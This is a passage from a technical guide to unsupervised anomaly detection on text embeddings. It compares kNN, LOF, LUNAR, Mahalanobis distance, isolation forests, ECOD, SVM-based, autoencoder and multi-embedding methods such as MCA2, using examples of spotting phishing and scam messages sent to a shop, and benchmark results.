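LOF takes more computation than kNN at the start because it needs the density of every reference text. For 10,000 texts, there are about 50 million pairs to compare. If the shop stores the results, scoring a new message takes little more computation than with kNN. A search index can avoid many comparisons when the data has few coordinates. In tests by Breunig and colleagues, the index worked very well with 2 or 5 coordinates but lost much of its advantage with 10 or 20. They expect that every pair must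 be compared in very high dimensions. Their largest test of detection quality used 64 coordinates, far fewer than an embedding has.

### LUNAR

Both kNN and LOF apply a fixed formula to distances between neighbours, whereas LUNAR trains a small neural network to learn the formula. The network takes as input only the distances from a text to its k nearest reference texts, not the text's embedding, and outputs a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (anomalous). It has four hidden layers of 256 units each.

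To learn the difference between normal and anomalous, the network needs examples of both, but the reference set contains only normal texts. Goodge and colleagues therefore generate artificial anomalies, one for each normal example. They scale every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and use two methods:

- They place some points at random across the whole range of the data and slightly beyond it.
- They copy other points from normal examples and add a little random noise to about 30% of the coordinates.

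Random points are often so far from the normal data that the network learns little from them, whereas noisy copies are harder to tell apart from the normal data. On sensor data from a storage system, noisy copies alone gave an AUROC of 0.933 and random points alone gave 0.663. On scanned digits, random points did better, with 0.999 against 0.938 for noisy copies. Mixing the two gave good results on both datasets.

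The eight messages show a limit of this design. With k = 2, the network receives the distances 4 and 8 both for the new message at 26 and for the reference message at 22, whose nearest neighbours are at 18 and 14. It must give both messages the same score, so it can't flag 26 without also flagging 22. For the message at 5 it receives 2 and 3, a pair that matches none of the reference messages. It could give that pair a high score, but only if it happens to learn to do so from the artificial anomalies. LUNAR also can't reproduce LOF, since LOF uses the distances from each neighbour to its own neighbours as well.

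LUNAR depends less on k than LOF and kNN do. When Goodge and colleagues raised k from 2 to 200 on the storage data, the AUROC of LOF fell from 0.82 to 0.56 and that of kNN from 0.86 to 0.62, while LUNAR's fell only from 0.94 to 0.90. This matters to a builder without labels, who has no direct way to find the best k. At k = 100, LUNAR also beat the nine other detectors on seven of the eight datasets.

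LUNAR assumes that a text's distances to its nearest neighbours can separate normal texts from anomalies, and that its artificial anomalies are similar enough to real ones for the network to learn the difference. For embeddings, the second assumption is the weaker one. Goodge and colleagues used tables with at most 64 columns and left very high dimensions to future work. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the random points would be too far from the normal texts for the network to learn much from them, and the best amount of noise to add to the copies may differ. LUNAR still did well on text embeddings in NLP-ADBench, and PyOD's *Text and Image Detectors* documentation makes it the default for text for that reason. LUNAR has to search for neighbours and train a network, but the network stays small because its input is k distances rather than 3,072 numbers.

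### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text is from the centre of the reference set, rather than from individual neighbours, relative to how much the reference texts vary in that direction. The formula is D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is the text's embedding and μ is the average reference embedding. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

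With one coordinate, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The eight reference messages have a mean of 8.75 and a standard deviation of 7.95, so the message at 26 scores 2.17 and the possible phishing message, at 5, scores 0.47. The possible phishing message now looks more ordinary than seven of the eight reference messages because it lies in the gap between the two topics, near the overall centre. The method typically fails in this way because it assumes that normal texts form a single cloud, but a shop's normal mail usually covers many topics. Computing a separate mean for each topic would help if the shop had topic labels or could find the topics by clustering.

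Mahalanobis distance is useful because it accounts for correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the centre in Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first point and 4.47 for the second, because a high value on one coordinate rarely occurs with a low value on the other.

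By default, PyOD standardises embeddings before it applies any detector, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising prevents a few highly variable coordinates from dominating the distances, but it leaves correlations in place, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) would still look equally far away. It also changes each vector's length, so Euclidean and cosine distance may no longer rank neighbours in the same order.

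Σ is hard to estimate for embeddings. With the 3,072 coordinates of text-embedding-3-large, it has about 4.7 million separate entries. The formula uses the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist unless there are more reference texts than coordinates, so the 3,000 messages in Xiao and Fan's SMS task would be too few. Somewhat larger sets are still a problem because the estimated Σ will, by chance, show almost no variation in some directions, and tiny differences in those directions will produce huge scores.

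Builders commonly remedy this by adding a small constant to the variances, which limits the influence of any one direction, or by first reducing the number of coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the original coordinates with fewer new ones that capture most of the variation. The main setting is then the size of the constant or the number of new coordinates. The inverse takes a lot of computation, but the shop computes it only once. Without PCA, scoring each new message then takes about 9 million multiplications, regardless of the size of the reference set. None of the three text benchmarks tests Mahalanobis distance as a detector, so its results on their datasets are unknown.

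### Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures how many random splits it takes to separate a text from the rest. The method relies on anomalies being few and different from the other texts, so that few splits are needed to isolate them. *Isolation Forest*, which introduced the method in 2008, contrasts it with detectors that first build a profile of normal data.

To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the reference texts, usually 256. It picks a random coordinate, then a random value between the sample's lowest and highest on that coordinate. Texts below the value go to one branch and the rest to the other. The algorithm splits each branch in the same way until the branch holds a single text or is eight splits deep. The limit is eight because a perfectly even tree would isolate all 256 texts after eight splits (2⁸ = 256). A typical forest has 100 such trees. The MathWorks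 version also uses 256 texts per tree, or the whole reference set if it is smaller.

To score a new text, the algorithm sends it down every tree and counts the splits on its path. If the path ends in a branch that still holds several texts, the algorithm adds an estimate of the number of splits needed to separate them. The score is 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), where E[h] is the average path length over all trees and c(n) is the expected path length in a random tree of n texts. This expected length is c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

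For n = 256, c is about 10.2. A text with an average path of 5 therefore scores 2^(−5/10.2), or about 0.71. A text with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5, and scores approach 1 as paths get shorter.

In the example with eight messages, trees built on all eight with no depth limit give an expected path length of 3.53 for the message at 5 and 2.34 for the one at 26. With c(8) = 3.44, the scores are 0.49 and 0.62. The message at 26 is easy to isolate because it lies at the edge. However, every split falls between 0 and 22, so 26 always follows the same path as the reference message at 22 and gets the same score, as would a message at 26,000. When the reference set contains only normal texts, an isolation forest's score doesn't reflect how far beyond their range a new text lies.

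*Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2012) points out that sampling reduces computation and can reduce masking. A random sample of 256 messages from the email collection of Cao and colleagues contains only about ten of its 146 spam emails. These are easier to separate from each other and from the genuine mail than all 146 would be, which may help explain the isolation forest's good results on this collection.

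The weakness on embeddings comes from the short paths. Each split tests one coordinate, so a path of at most eight splits can test at most eight of the 3,072. If an anomaly has extreme values on many coordinates, almost any path will test one of them, but eight coordinates are too few if the anomaly differs only by small shifts spread over all 3,072.

For example, suppose that coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that an anomaly differs from a normal text by a shift of 0.2 in each. On one coordinate, even a detector given the direction of the shift would rank the anomaly above a normal text only 56% of the time. Squared distance from the centre would rank it correctly about 86% of the time over all 3,072 coordinates, but only about 52% of the time over eight, compared with 50% for guessing.

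Averaging over 100 trees helps because the paths can then test up to 800 coordinates in total. But each split records only which side of a random value the text falls on, which is a crude measure of a small shift. Liu and colleagues report that isolation forests work well in high-dimensional data with many irrelevant attributes. That case differs from an embedding in which most coordinates carry a little of the signal. Picking out the useful coordinates beforehand would also be hard because the number of possible subsets is enormous. The *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* discusses this problem for outlier detection in general.

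Several variants split the space differently. The extended isolation forest, as described in SWI-Prolog's *isolation_forest*, uses randomly tilted planes instead of single coordinates. Each split then uses many coordinates, but this wouldn't solve the problem in the example. The anomaly's total shift is 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11 standard deviations, but a random direction typically captures only 1/√3,072 of it, or 0.2 standard deviations, the same as a single coordinate. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) also lists INNE as a descendant of the isolation forest. INNE uses spheres that depend on distances over all coordinates at once.

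The main settings of an isolation forest are the number of trees and the sample size. With 100 trees, scoring a message takes at most 800 comparisons, however large the reference set is. kNN takes 31 million multiplications.

### ECOD

*ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats every coordinate separately. It is based on the idea that outliers lie in the tails of a distribution, meaning its extreme low or high end. For each coordinate, the algorithm finds the share of texts with a value at least as low as that of the text being scored, and the share with a value at least as high. It takes the negative logarithm of each share, so rarer values give larger numbers.

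The algorithm then adds these numbers over all coordinates in three ways: using only the low tails, using only the high tails, and using a tail chosen for each coordinate by its skewness, a measure of which side of the distribution has the longer tail. The largest of the three totals is the anomaly score. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the shares, which would give a joint probability if the coordinates were independent.

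In tests on 30 tables of numerical data, the full method, which chooses tails by skewness, had an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.781 for a version that averaged the low and high totals.

In the example, the new message and the eight reference messages give nine values. The message at 26 has the highest, so its high-tail share is 1/9 and its score is −ln(1/9), or 2.20. The message at 5 has four values below it and four above, so both of its shares are 5/9 and its score is 0.59, the lowest possible. ECOD therefore ranks 26 above 5, as does every other detector applied to the two messages so far except LOF. It also gives the genuine password reset at 0 a score of 2.20, because it uses only the order of the values and 0 is the lowest.

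Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ECOD isn't designed for data with several clusters, where an outlier can lie between clusters and so in neither tail. ECOD can also miss a text that is unusual only in its combination of values. Suppose the two correlated coordinates from the Mahalanobis example each follow a normal distribution. The ordinary point (1, 1) is moderately high on both, so its high-tail total is 3.68. The very unusual point (1, −1) is high on one and low on the other, so its low-tail and high-tail totals are both 2.01. Even if the choice by skewness picks the right tail for each coordinate, the total only reaches 3.68. ECOD therefore never ranks the unusual point above the ordinary one here, although the unusual point's Mahalanobis distance is more than four times as large.

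Such combinations are a particular concern in embeddings, whose individual coordinates rarely mean anything on their own. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the distances between texts, and Goodge and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the scores of kNN, LOF and LUNAR either. It can change the scores of ECOD and the isolation forest, because both depend on the particular coordinates the embedding model uses.

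A speech dataset with 400 numbers for each recording is the most similar to text embeddings of the 30 datasets. ECOD reached an AUROC of only 0.485 on it. kNN, LOF, the isolation forest and the one-class SVM scored slightly lower, so distance and density methods failed on it too. In a two-dimensional plot, the outliers are mixed in with the normal points.

ECOD has no settings to choose, which is an advantage when there are no labels, whereas HBOS needs a number of bins for its histograms. ECOD can also show how much each coordinate contributed to a score. In medical data this could point a doctor to an unusual cell size, but learning that embedding coordinate 1,847 was high is little use to the shop.

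ECOD's running time grows in proportion to the number of texts times the number of coordinates. It took 5.2 seconds on a laptop for 10,000 records with 1,000 coordinates. On a table of internet advertisements with 1,966 records and 1,555 coordinates, it took 1.9 seconds, compared with 4.2 for the one-class SVM, 5.3 for kNN, 5.6 for the isolation forest and 6.1 for LOF. The isolation forest is much faster than the neighbour-based methods only on larger collections. On the slowest of the 30 tables, the isolation forest took 7.7 seconds, kNN took 134 and ECOD took about one second.

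### One-class SVM and Deep SVDD

Boundary methods learn a region that contains most of the reference set and score a text by its position relative to the edge. The one-class SVM measures the similarity between texts with a kernel, usually K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster.

This kernel maps every text into a space with many more dimensions, where the algorithm searches for a flat surface that separates the reference texts from the origin by the widest margin. In the original space, this surface becomes a curved boundary, possibly in several pieces, around the areas where reference texts are common. The anomaly score is ρ − Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where training sets the threshold ρ and the weights αᵢ. Many of the weights are usually zero, and only the reference texts with non-zero weights, called support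 vectors, affect the score.

A second setting, ν, limits the fraction of reference texts that can fall outside the boundary. With 10,000 texts and ν = 0.1, at most 1,000 can fall outside and at least 1,000 become support vectors. At ν = 1, all the weights are equal, and the score depends only on the average similarity to the reference set. This amounts to kernel density estimation, which Xiao and Fan include in their benchmark as a separate detector.

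The one-class SVM assumes that a single γ suits the whole reference set, and it typically fails because γ is poorly chosen. A common default is 1 divided by the number of coordinates, here 1/3,072. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is at most 4, so every similarity lies between 0.9987 and 1. The detector then mostly measures the distance to one weighted centre and can no longer draw separate boundaries around separate topics.

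With standardised coordinates, two unrelated texts have a squared distance of around 2 × 3,072, and the same γ gives a reasonable similarity of exp(−2), or 0.14. If γ is far too large, each reference text has almost no similarity to any other text, and nearly all new texts look equally strange.

Training is slow for large reference sets because the algorithm uses the similarity between each pair of texts, and 10,000 texts form about 50 million pairs. Scoring is faster than with kNN if there are few support vectors, but at ν = 0.5 at least half of the reference texts are support vectors, which reduces scoring time by at most half.

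Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network φ that turns each embedding x into a shorter vector. Training pulls the vectors of the reference texts towards a fixed centre c, and the anomaly score is ‖φ(x) − c‖². The assumption is that a network trained to bring normal texts together will leave anomalies further from c.

Training does not guarantee this. A network that mapped every text to the centre would meet the training goal perfectly and give every text a score of zero. The usual design makes this harder by leaving out the constants that neural networks normally add in each layer. A milder form of the problem can remain, because a network trained only on normal texts may discard the information in the embedding that would have revealed an anomaly. Using one centre also pulls together topics that the embedding model had kept apart.

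The main settings are network size, output length and amount of training, and a builder without labels has little basis for choosing them. After training, scoring takes little compute. A single layer that reduces 3,072 numbers to 128 needs about 393,000 multiplications per message, and the shop no longer has to keep the reference embeddings. But Li and colleagues found that Deep SVDD with OpenAI embeddings did worse than guessing on four of their eight datasets.

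## Scoring by reconstruction and by contrast

A reconstruction detector compresses an embedding into fewer numbers, rebuilds the embedding from them, and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Like Deep SVDD, it learns from the reference set alone, but it is trained to preserve information about normal texts instead of pulling them towards one point. A detector trained on parcel questions and refund requests should reconstruct similar texts well and other kinds of text badly. A contrastive detector compares two representations of the same text and scores how badly they match. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCA2, which combines both kinds of score and uses several embedding models at once.

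### Principal components

PCA can serve as a detector as well as a preparatory step. It finds the direction in which the reference embeddings vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variation. The detector keeps the first d directions, v₁ to v_d. For a new embedding x, it subtracts the average reference embedding μ and computes the d numbers (x − μ)·vⱼ. These numbers are the bottleneck, because the detector discards everything else about the text. It then rebuilds the embedding as x̂ = μ + Σ ((x − μ)·vⱼ)vⱼ, and the anomaly score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

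Suppose embeddings had two coordinates and the reference texts lay along the line y = x, between (−3, −3) and (3, 3), with their average at (0, 0). One direction, along the line, is enough to describe them. A detector that keeps only that direction reconstructs a normal text slightly off the line, at (2.1, 1.9), as (2, 2), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. It reconstructs the point (2, −2), which has no component along the line, as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8.

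PCA reconstructs the point (30, 30) exactly, so it scores 0, although it is 38 away from the nearest reference text. kNN would rank it as by far the strangest of the three. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that, for PCA in general, there are points arbitrarily far from all the normal data that still have zero error.

Scaling embeddings to length 1 rules out the extreme version of this failure, because no two embeddings can then be more than 2 apart, and the line y = x meets the circle of radius 1 at only two points. A milder version remains in higher dimensions. If PCA keeps 128 directions, the embeddings of length 1 that it can rebuild perfectly form a 127-dimensional surface, and the normal texts may occupy only small patches of it. Standardising the coordinates, as PyOD does by default, also stretches the sphere, so distances can exceed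 2 again.

An example with three coordinates shows how the width of the bottleneck matters. Half of the shop's reference messages are parcel questions near (1, 0, 0) and half are refund requests near (0, 1, 0), and they vary slightly in the first two coordinates only. A scam that borrows wording from both topics is at (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the report of the fire is at (0, 0, 1). All these vectors have length 1.

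| Numbers in the bottleneck | Parcel question | Scam | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always returns the average) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no numbers in the bottleneck, the scam looks more normal than a genuine parcel question because it lies nearer the average. With one number, the scam correctly looks less normal than the parcel question. Two numbers can describe every point in the plane that contains both topics, so the scam scores zero, and three numbers can copy any text. The shop can't tell these last three cases apart using normal messages alone, because the parcel question scores zero in all of them.

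A bottleneck that is too wide also makes the reference scores a poor basis for a threshold. With 3,000 reference messages, PCA can find at most 2,999 directions of variation. Keeping them all gives every reference message an error of zero, while new genuine messages still have some error. A threshold taken from the reference scores would flag nearly every new message.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder replaces the straight directions of PCA with two neural networks. The encoder turns the embedding into a short vector, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an embedding. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error on the reference set. Liu and colleagues use an autoencoder that reduces a 3,072-number embedding to 512 numbers, then 256, then a code of 128, and expands it back through layers of 256 and 512. Rebuilding one embedding takes about 3.5 million multiplications,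 about a ninth as many as kNN with 10,000 reference texts.

If the networks only multiply and add, they can at best find the same subspace as PCA, and they miss the same outliers. Most autoencoders therefore apply a non-linear function between layers, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the autoencoder follow curved patterns in the reference set. Far enough from the reference texts, though, moving further away no longer switches any ReLU unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one again. In Bouman and Heskes's experiments on two-dimensional data, some regions well outside the data had lower errors than much of the normal data. Sigmoid functions, which level off at both ends, mostly prevented this but left a region of low error between two separate clusters.

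The same happened with real images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then decoded a chosen code into an image that resembled none of the three. The autoencoder reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed real digit. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two better than any real digit. The problem appeared only with some random starting values, and sometimes disappeared in one round of training and returned in the next.

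Narrowing the code does not always prevent such failures. Researchers often blame them on a code so wide that the network copies its input, but the code here has only two numbers, far too few to copy an image. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots directly. The shop could do this by decoding many codes and looking for vectors that have a low error but are far from all reference messages. Such a vector may not correspond to any text a person could write, so finding one reveals a gap in the detector but doesn't show that a real message could get past it.

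In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) describe two opposite failures that match the table. An autoencoder with too much capacity can learn the whole flat space that contains the normal groups, including the empty parts between them. One with too little capacity keeps mainly what the groups have in common and loses what distinguishes each one, which causes false alarms. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the first failure, because it never penalises the network for reconstructing inputs outside the reference set.

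Yamaç and colleagues add that penalty without using real anomalies. They disturb a normal example by a controlled amount, train the network to return the clean version, and penalize output that stays too close to the disturbed one. This protects only against the kinds of disturbance used in training. They tested the method on images and heart recordings, and it is unclear which disturbances would resemble real anomalies in text embeddings.

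Contamination is another problem, because an autoencoder trained on an archive that contains fifty copies of a scam learns to rebuild the scam too. Robust PCA handles this by allowing some of the data to be arbitrarily corrupted, but it can't score new items. *Robust, Deep and Inductive Anomaly Detection* (Chalapathy and colleagues, 2017) introduces an autoencoder that makes the same allowance and can score them. *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2020) adds a layer between encoder and decoder that keeps only the subspace in which most of the codes lie. The layer was tested on both documents and images. *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) extends the idea to a group of autoencoders, each of which, according to Xiao and Fan, uses nearest neighbours to help find the normal subspace.

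All of these methods need the normal texts to dominate the subspace they recover. A few odd messages whose embeddings point in different directions shouldn't change the subspace much, but the embeddings of hundreds of near-identical scams point the same way and are harder to exclude from it.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each text as a probability distribution instead of a single point. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs the mean m and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of ½(m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each number in the code. The penalty is zero when m is 0 and σ is 1, so it pulls all the codes towards the standard normal distribution.

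This penalty could catch the point (30, 30). Suppose the code is the position along the line and σ is 1. The penalty is then ½ × 30² = 450, compared with at most 4.5 for the reference texts, whose positions run from −3 to 3. A detector that scores by squared error alone loses this advantage.

The penalty can also be too strong. If it outweighs the gain from accurate reconstruction, the encoder gives every text nearly the same code and the decoder returns roughly the average embedding, as in the first row of the table. The score then measures little more than the text's distance from that average.

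Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this happened in their tests. With text-embedding-3-large, the VAE had a lower AUROC than the plain autoencoder on all ten datasets. On the six from TAD-Bench, its AUROC was also within 0.015 of that of ECOD, which adds up how extreme each coordinate is. On hate speech, the two scored 0.346 and 0.347, while the plain autoencoder scored 0.611. A VAE that had learned the structure of normal text would be unlikely to match ECOD's scores so closely.

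Both kinds of autoencoder remain in use. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) applied them, along with LUNAR and LOF, to users' messages to find dissatisfaction with an AI system. The detectors were chosen based on their AUPRC on the emotional texts and film reviews in NLP-ADBench, which seemed closer to the task than spam.

### Two meanings of "contrastive"

"Contrastive" usually describes a way of training an embedding model. For each text, the loss function uses one partner that should be close, such as a paraphrase, and many other texts that should be far away. The loss is lower when the model places the text closer to its partner than to the others. This training happens before detection, so any ordinary detector can score the resulting embeddings. Many available embedding models were trained this way.

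*VID-AD* (2026) uses contrast in this sense. It fine-tunes BERT on text descriptions, processing each description twice to make a matching pair. The two versions differ because the network randomly switches off some of its units on each pass. Training pushes contradictory descriptions away from the pair. The anomaly score is based on similarity to the training texts, much as in kNN. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) adds a contrastive loss to a one-class loss to detect machine-written text, but it needs labels.

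Contrastive scoring measures the mismatch between two representations of the same text. The detector learns how the two correspond for normal texts, and it gives a new text a higher anomaly score when they correspond less well. For example, the position of a refund request in one model's embedding space might largely determine its position in another's. A message about a fire might break that pattern even if neither of its positions looked odd alone.

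### How MCA2 works

MCA2 learns from normal texts only. It scores a text in five steps:

1. Each of K embedding models turns the text into an embedding.
2. A separate autoencoder for each model produces a 128-number code and a squared error.
3. For each pair of models, the detector compares the text's two codes and computes a contrastive score. The contrastive score for one model is its average over the other models.
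4. A small network looks at each embedding, reduced to 128 numbers by PCA, and assigns the models weights that add up to 1.
5. The final score is Σ wₖ(α·rₖ + β·cₖ), where wₖ is the weight of model k, rₖ its squared error and cₖ its contrastive score. The builder sets α and β.

The contrastive score comes from InfoNCE, a standard loss for contrastive training. The score is ln D − s/τ, where s is the cosine similarity between the text's codes from two models and τ is 0.5. D is the sum of e^(similarity/τ) over the other texts in the same batch, counting each once with its code from the other model and once with its code from the same model.

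Liu and colleagues call the fraction e^(s/τ)/D a matching probability, but as printed it can exceed 1. The usual formula, which *VID-AD* follows, prevents this by including the matching pair in the denominator. In a batch of two texts with perfectly matching codes and all other similarities at 0, the printed fraction is e²/2, or about 3.7. Adding the matching pair to the denominator gives 0.79.

The difference hardly matters in larger batches. With 256 texts, D has 510 terms, and a perfect match scores 4.23 with the printed formula and 4.25 with the usual one. For a single pair of models, the two formulas always rank texts in the same order, though averaging over pairs and adding the reconstruction error could change that order slightly. Only the released code can show which formula produced the published results.

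The denominator makes a text's score depend on the other texts in its batch. Raising the text's similarity to all of them by 0.5 adds 1 to the contrastive score, as much as lowering the similarity of its own two codes by 0.5. Anyone scoring messages one at a time would have to supply comparison texts, presumably from the reference set. A lone anomaly unlike all of them would have a small denominator D, which lowers its score and makes it harder to detect.

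This could also distort an evaluation. If most of a batch were anomalies from one category, such as food stories, they would resemble each other, and the larger D would raise all their scores. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they grouped the test texts. Repeating the evaluation with a fixed set of normal comparison texts would show whether grouping contributed to the results.

Training has two stages. In the first, the autoencoders learn to reduce the squared error and the contrastive loss, with all the models weighted equally. In the second, the autoencoders stay fixed and only the weighting network learns, minimising the same weighted loss on normal texts. This favours whichever model has the lowest loss on those texts, which may not be the one that best detects anomalies. Models with small embedding values also tend to have small squared errors, regardless of how well they detect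 anomalies.

### Where MCA2's gain comes from

Liu and colleagues tested MCA2 on four datasets from NLP-ADBench and all six from TAD-Bench. They split every dataset as Li and colleagues did, with only normal texts for training, so the TAD-Bench training data had no contamination this time. One version of MCA2 uses the same three OpenAI models as TAD-Bench, and a mixed version uses text-embedding-3-large, BERT, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The baselines include eight detectors that each use a single embedding, three end-to-end methods, and NCMOD and RCPMOD, two existing methods that combine several representations.

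| Method | Embedding models | Average AUROC, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MCA2 | Three from OpenAI | 0.874 |
| LUNAR | 3-large | 0.829 |
| MCA2 | Mixed | 0.822 |
| RCPMOD | Three from OpenAI | 0.813 |
| Autoencoder | 3-large | 0.751 |
| NCMOD | Three from OpenAI | 0.739 |

By their count, MCA2 has the best AUROC on nine of the ten datasets, but that count uses the better of its two versions on each dataset. The OpenAI version alone beats every baseline on eight datasets, and the mixed version does so on three. The largest gain is on AG News, where AUROC rises from 0.900 with LUNAR to 0.948. On BBC news, email spam, the N24News articles and offensive tweets, the OpenAI version leads the best baseline by less than 0.01. It loses clearly on SMS spam, with 0.887 against 0.967 for DATE, an end-to-end method.

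MCA2's advantage over LUNAR is larger in AUPRC on some news datasets. On N24News, MCA2 scores 0.959 and LUNAR 0.429, though RCPMOD also scores 0.931. On hate speech, MCA2 has the highest AUPRC of any method at 0.181, compared with about 0.09 for random guessing.

Liu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on four datasets to find out which ones matter. The table also includes two of their single-model baselines.

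| Version | BBC | AG News | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-large, autoencoder | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.747 |
| 3-large, LUNAR | 0.977 | 0.900 | 0.826 | 0.573 | 0.819 |
| Three OpenAI models, no contrast | 0.979 | 0.881 | 0.659 | 0.518 | 0.759 |
| Three OpenAI models, no reconstruction loss | 0.978 | 0.945 | 0.835 | 0.634 | 0.848 |
| Three OpenAI models, full MCA2 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.838 | 0.636 | 0.852 |
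| Mixed models, no contrast | 0.972 | 0.892 | 0.558 | 0.459 | 0.720 |
| Mixed models, full MCA2 | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.791 | 0.489 | 0.801 |

Most of MCA2's gain over a plain autoencoder comes from the contrastive part. Going from one autoencoder to three adds only 0.012 to the average and lowers the result on two of the four datasets, so using several embedding models improves detection little without contrast. Adding contrast then raises the average by 0.093. Reconstruction contributes 0.004 with the OpenAI models, and the learned weights add at most about 0.005 on any dataset.

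This doesn't show that contrast needs several embedding models, because nobody has run MCA2 with two randomly altered versions of the same embedding, which would test contrast alone. The mixed models should offer the most complementary information, but they do worse than the three similar OpenAI models, though the mixture also includes weaker models. Using contrast doesn't guarantee good detection either, since RCPMOD uses it on the same three OpenAI embeddings and has a lower average score than LUNAR does on one.

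The test also removes contrast from training and scoring at once, so we can't tell which of the two matters. Liu and colleagues found that giving the contrastive score too much weight hurt performance on BBC news and LIAR2, and they advise relying mainly on reconstruction. That advice is hard to reconcile with the small effect of removing the reconstruction loss, unless contrast helps mostly by shaping the codes during training.

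The decoders' sigmoid output may have handicapped reconstruction, because a sigmoid produces only numbers between 0 and 1 and embeddings also contain negative numbers. The autoencoders can't reconstruct the embeddings properly unless the software rescales them first, and the published description doesn't include that step. The version without contrast still slightly outperformed the ordinary autoencoder on average, so any handicap was probably modest.

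The lead over LUNAR is less certain than the effect of contrast. Liu and colleagues chose the length of training, learning rates, batch size and balance between the scores separately for each dataset. For example, the weight β of the contrastive score is 0.1 for BBC news and 5 for N24News. They don't mention using separate labelled texts to make these choices, and the shop would have none. LUNAR also used only one embedding model. They did not try averaging its scores over the same three OpenAI models, which would be a simple and fairer comparison.

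Liu and colleagues' baselines help explain why LOF scored so poorly on email when the reference set contained spam. With text-embedding-3-large and only genuine mail in the reference set, their LOF baseline scored 0.834, about twice the score with contamination, which supports contamination as the main cause. Their isolation forest scored 0.884, close to the forest's result with contamination and far above Li and colleagues' result without it, so its apparent benefit from contamination was probably due to different settings.

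MCA2's main drawback is that it embeds each text several times. With the three OpenAI models, the shop would make three requests per message and receive 6,144 numbers instead of 3,072. The autoencoders need only about 7 million multiplications per message. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the expense and delay, and suggest that future systems could request embeddings only from the most useful models.

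### Other ways to compare representations

A detector can also combine several embedding models without contrastive training. Garg and Amaral Cejas (2026), in *Unsupervised Cross-Protocol Anomaly Analysis in Mobile Core Networks via Multi-Embedding Models Consensus*, converted 219,294 records of mobile network signals into text and embedded them with six models. They ran an isolation forest on each set of embeddings and counted how many models flagged each record. At least one model flagged 44.15% of the records, but all six flagged only 0.97%.

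Some of the records were artificial anomalies, made by swapping one group of fields between two genuine records. Every record that five or more models flagged was one of these. Voting can therefore produce a short list that is mostly worth checking, but it may miss anomalies that only one or two models flag. The models also disagreed so much that an operator using only one would see a very different set of alarms depending on the model.

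In *SCoNE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues instead combine representations through neighbourhoods. They look for normal regions that are consistent across all the representations, without first finding neighbours in each one separately.

Two representations can even come from a single embedding model. In *DiFA*, Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026) train a teacher decoder to rebuild the vectors of individual words in normal texts, then train a smaller student decoder to imitate the teacher on the same texts. A powerful teacher may partly rebuild the vector of an abnormal word, but the student has learned to imitate the teacher only on normal texts, so their outputs should differ. The score is the teacher's reconstruction error plus the difference between the two outputs.

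With BERT embeddings, this combined score located abnormal words with an average AUROC of 0.823 over three datasets, compared with 0.557 for an ordinary autoencoder. On spam, the autoencoder scored 0.385, worse than guessing. Qian and colleagues did not test the teacher's error alone, and their encoder also uses the surrounding words, so how much the student contributes is unknown.

*SIM* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later detector that four of the five researchers behind MCA2 also worked on. It divides each word's embedding into several parts and learns from artificial anomalies placed very close to normal words, without relying on reconstruction or contrast between models.

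## What NLP-ADBench measures and how to read its results

NLP-ADBench is one of the main sources of evidence about which detectors work on text embeddings when the reference set contains only normal text. Some of the published scores contradict each other, so a builder has to know which ones to rely on.

### Datasets and methods

Li and colleagues built the benchmark from eight public collections, using one category in each as the anomaly. They deleted most of the anomalous texts, so anomalies made up less than 10% of each dataset.

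| Dataset | Anomaly class | Normal texts | Anomalies | Share of anomalies overall | Share in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | World news | 94,427 | 3,780 | 3.85% | 11.8% |
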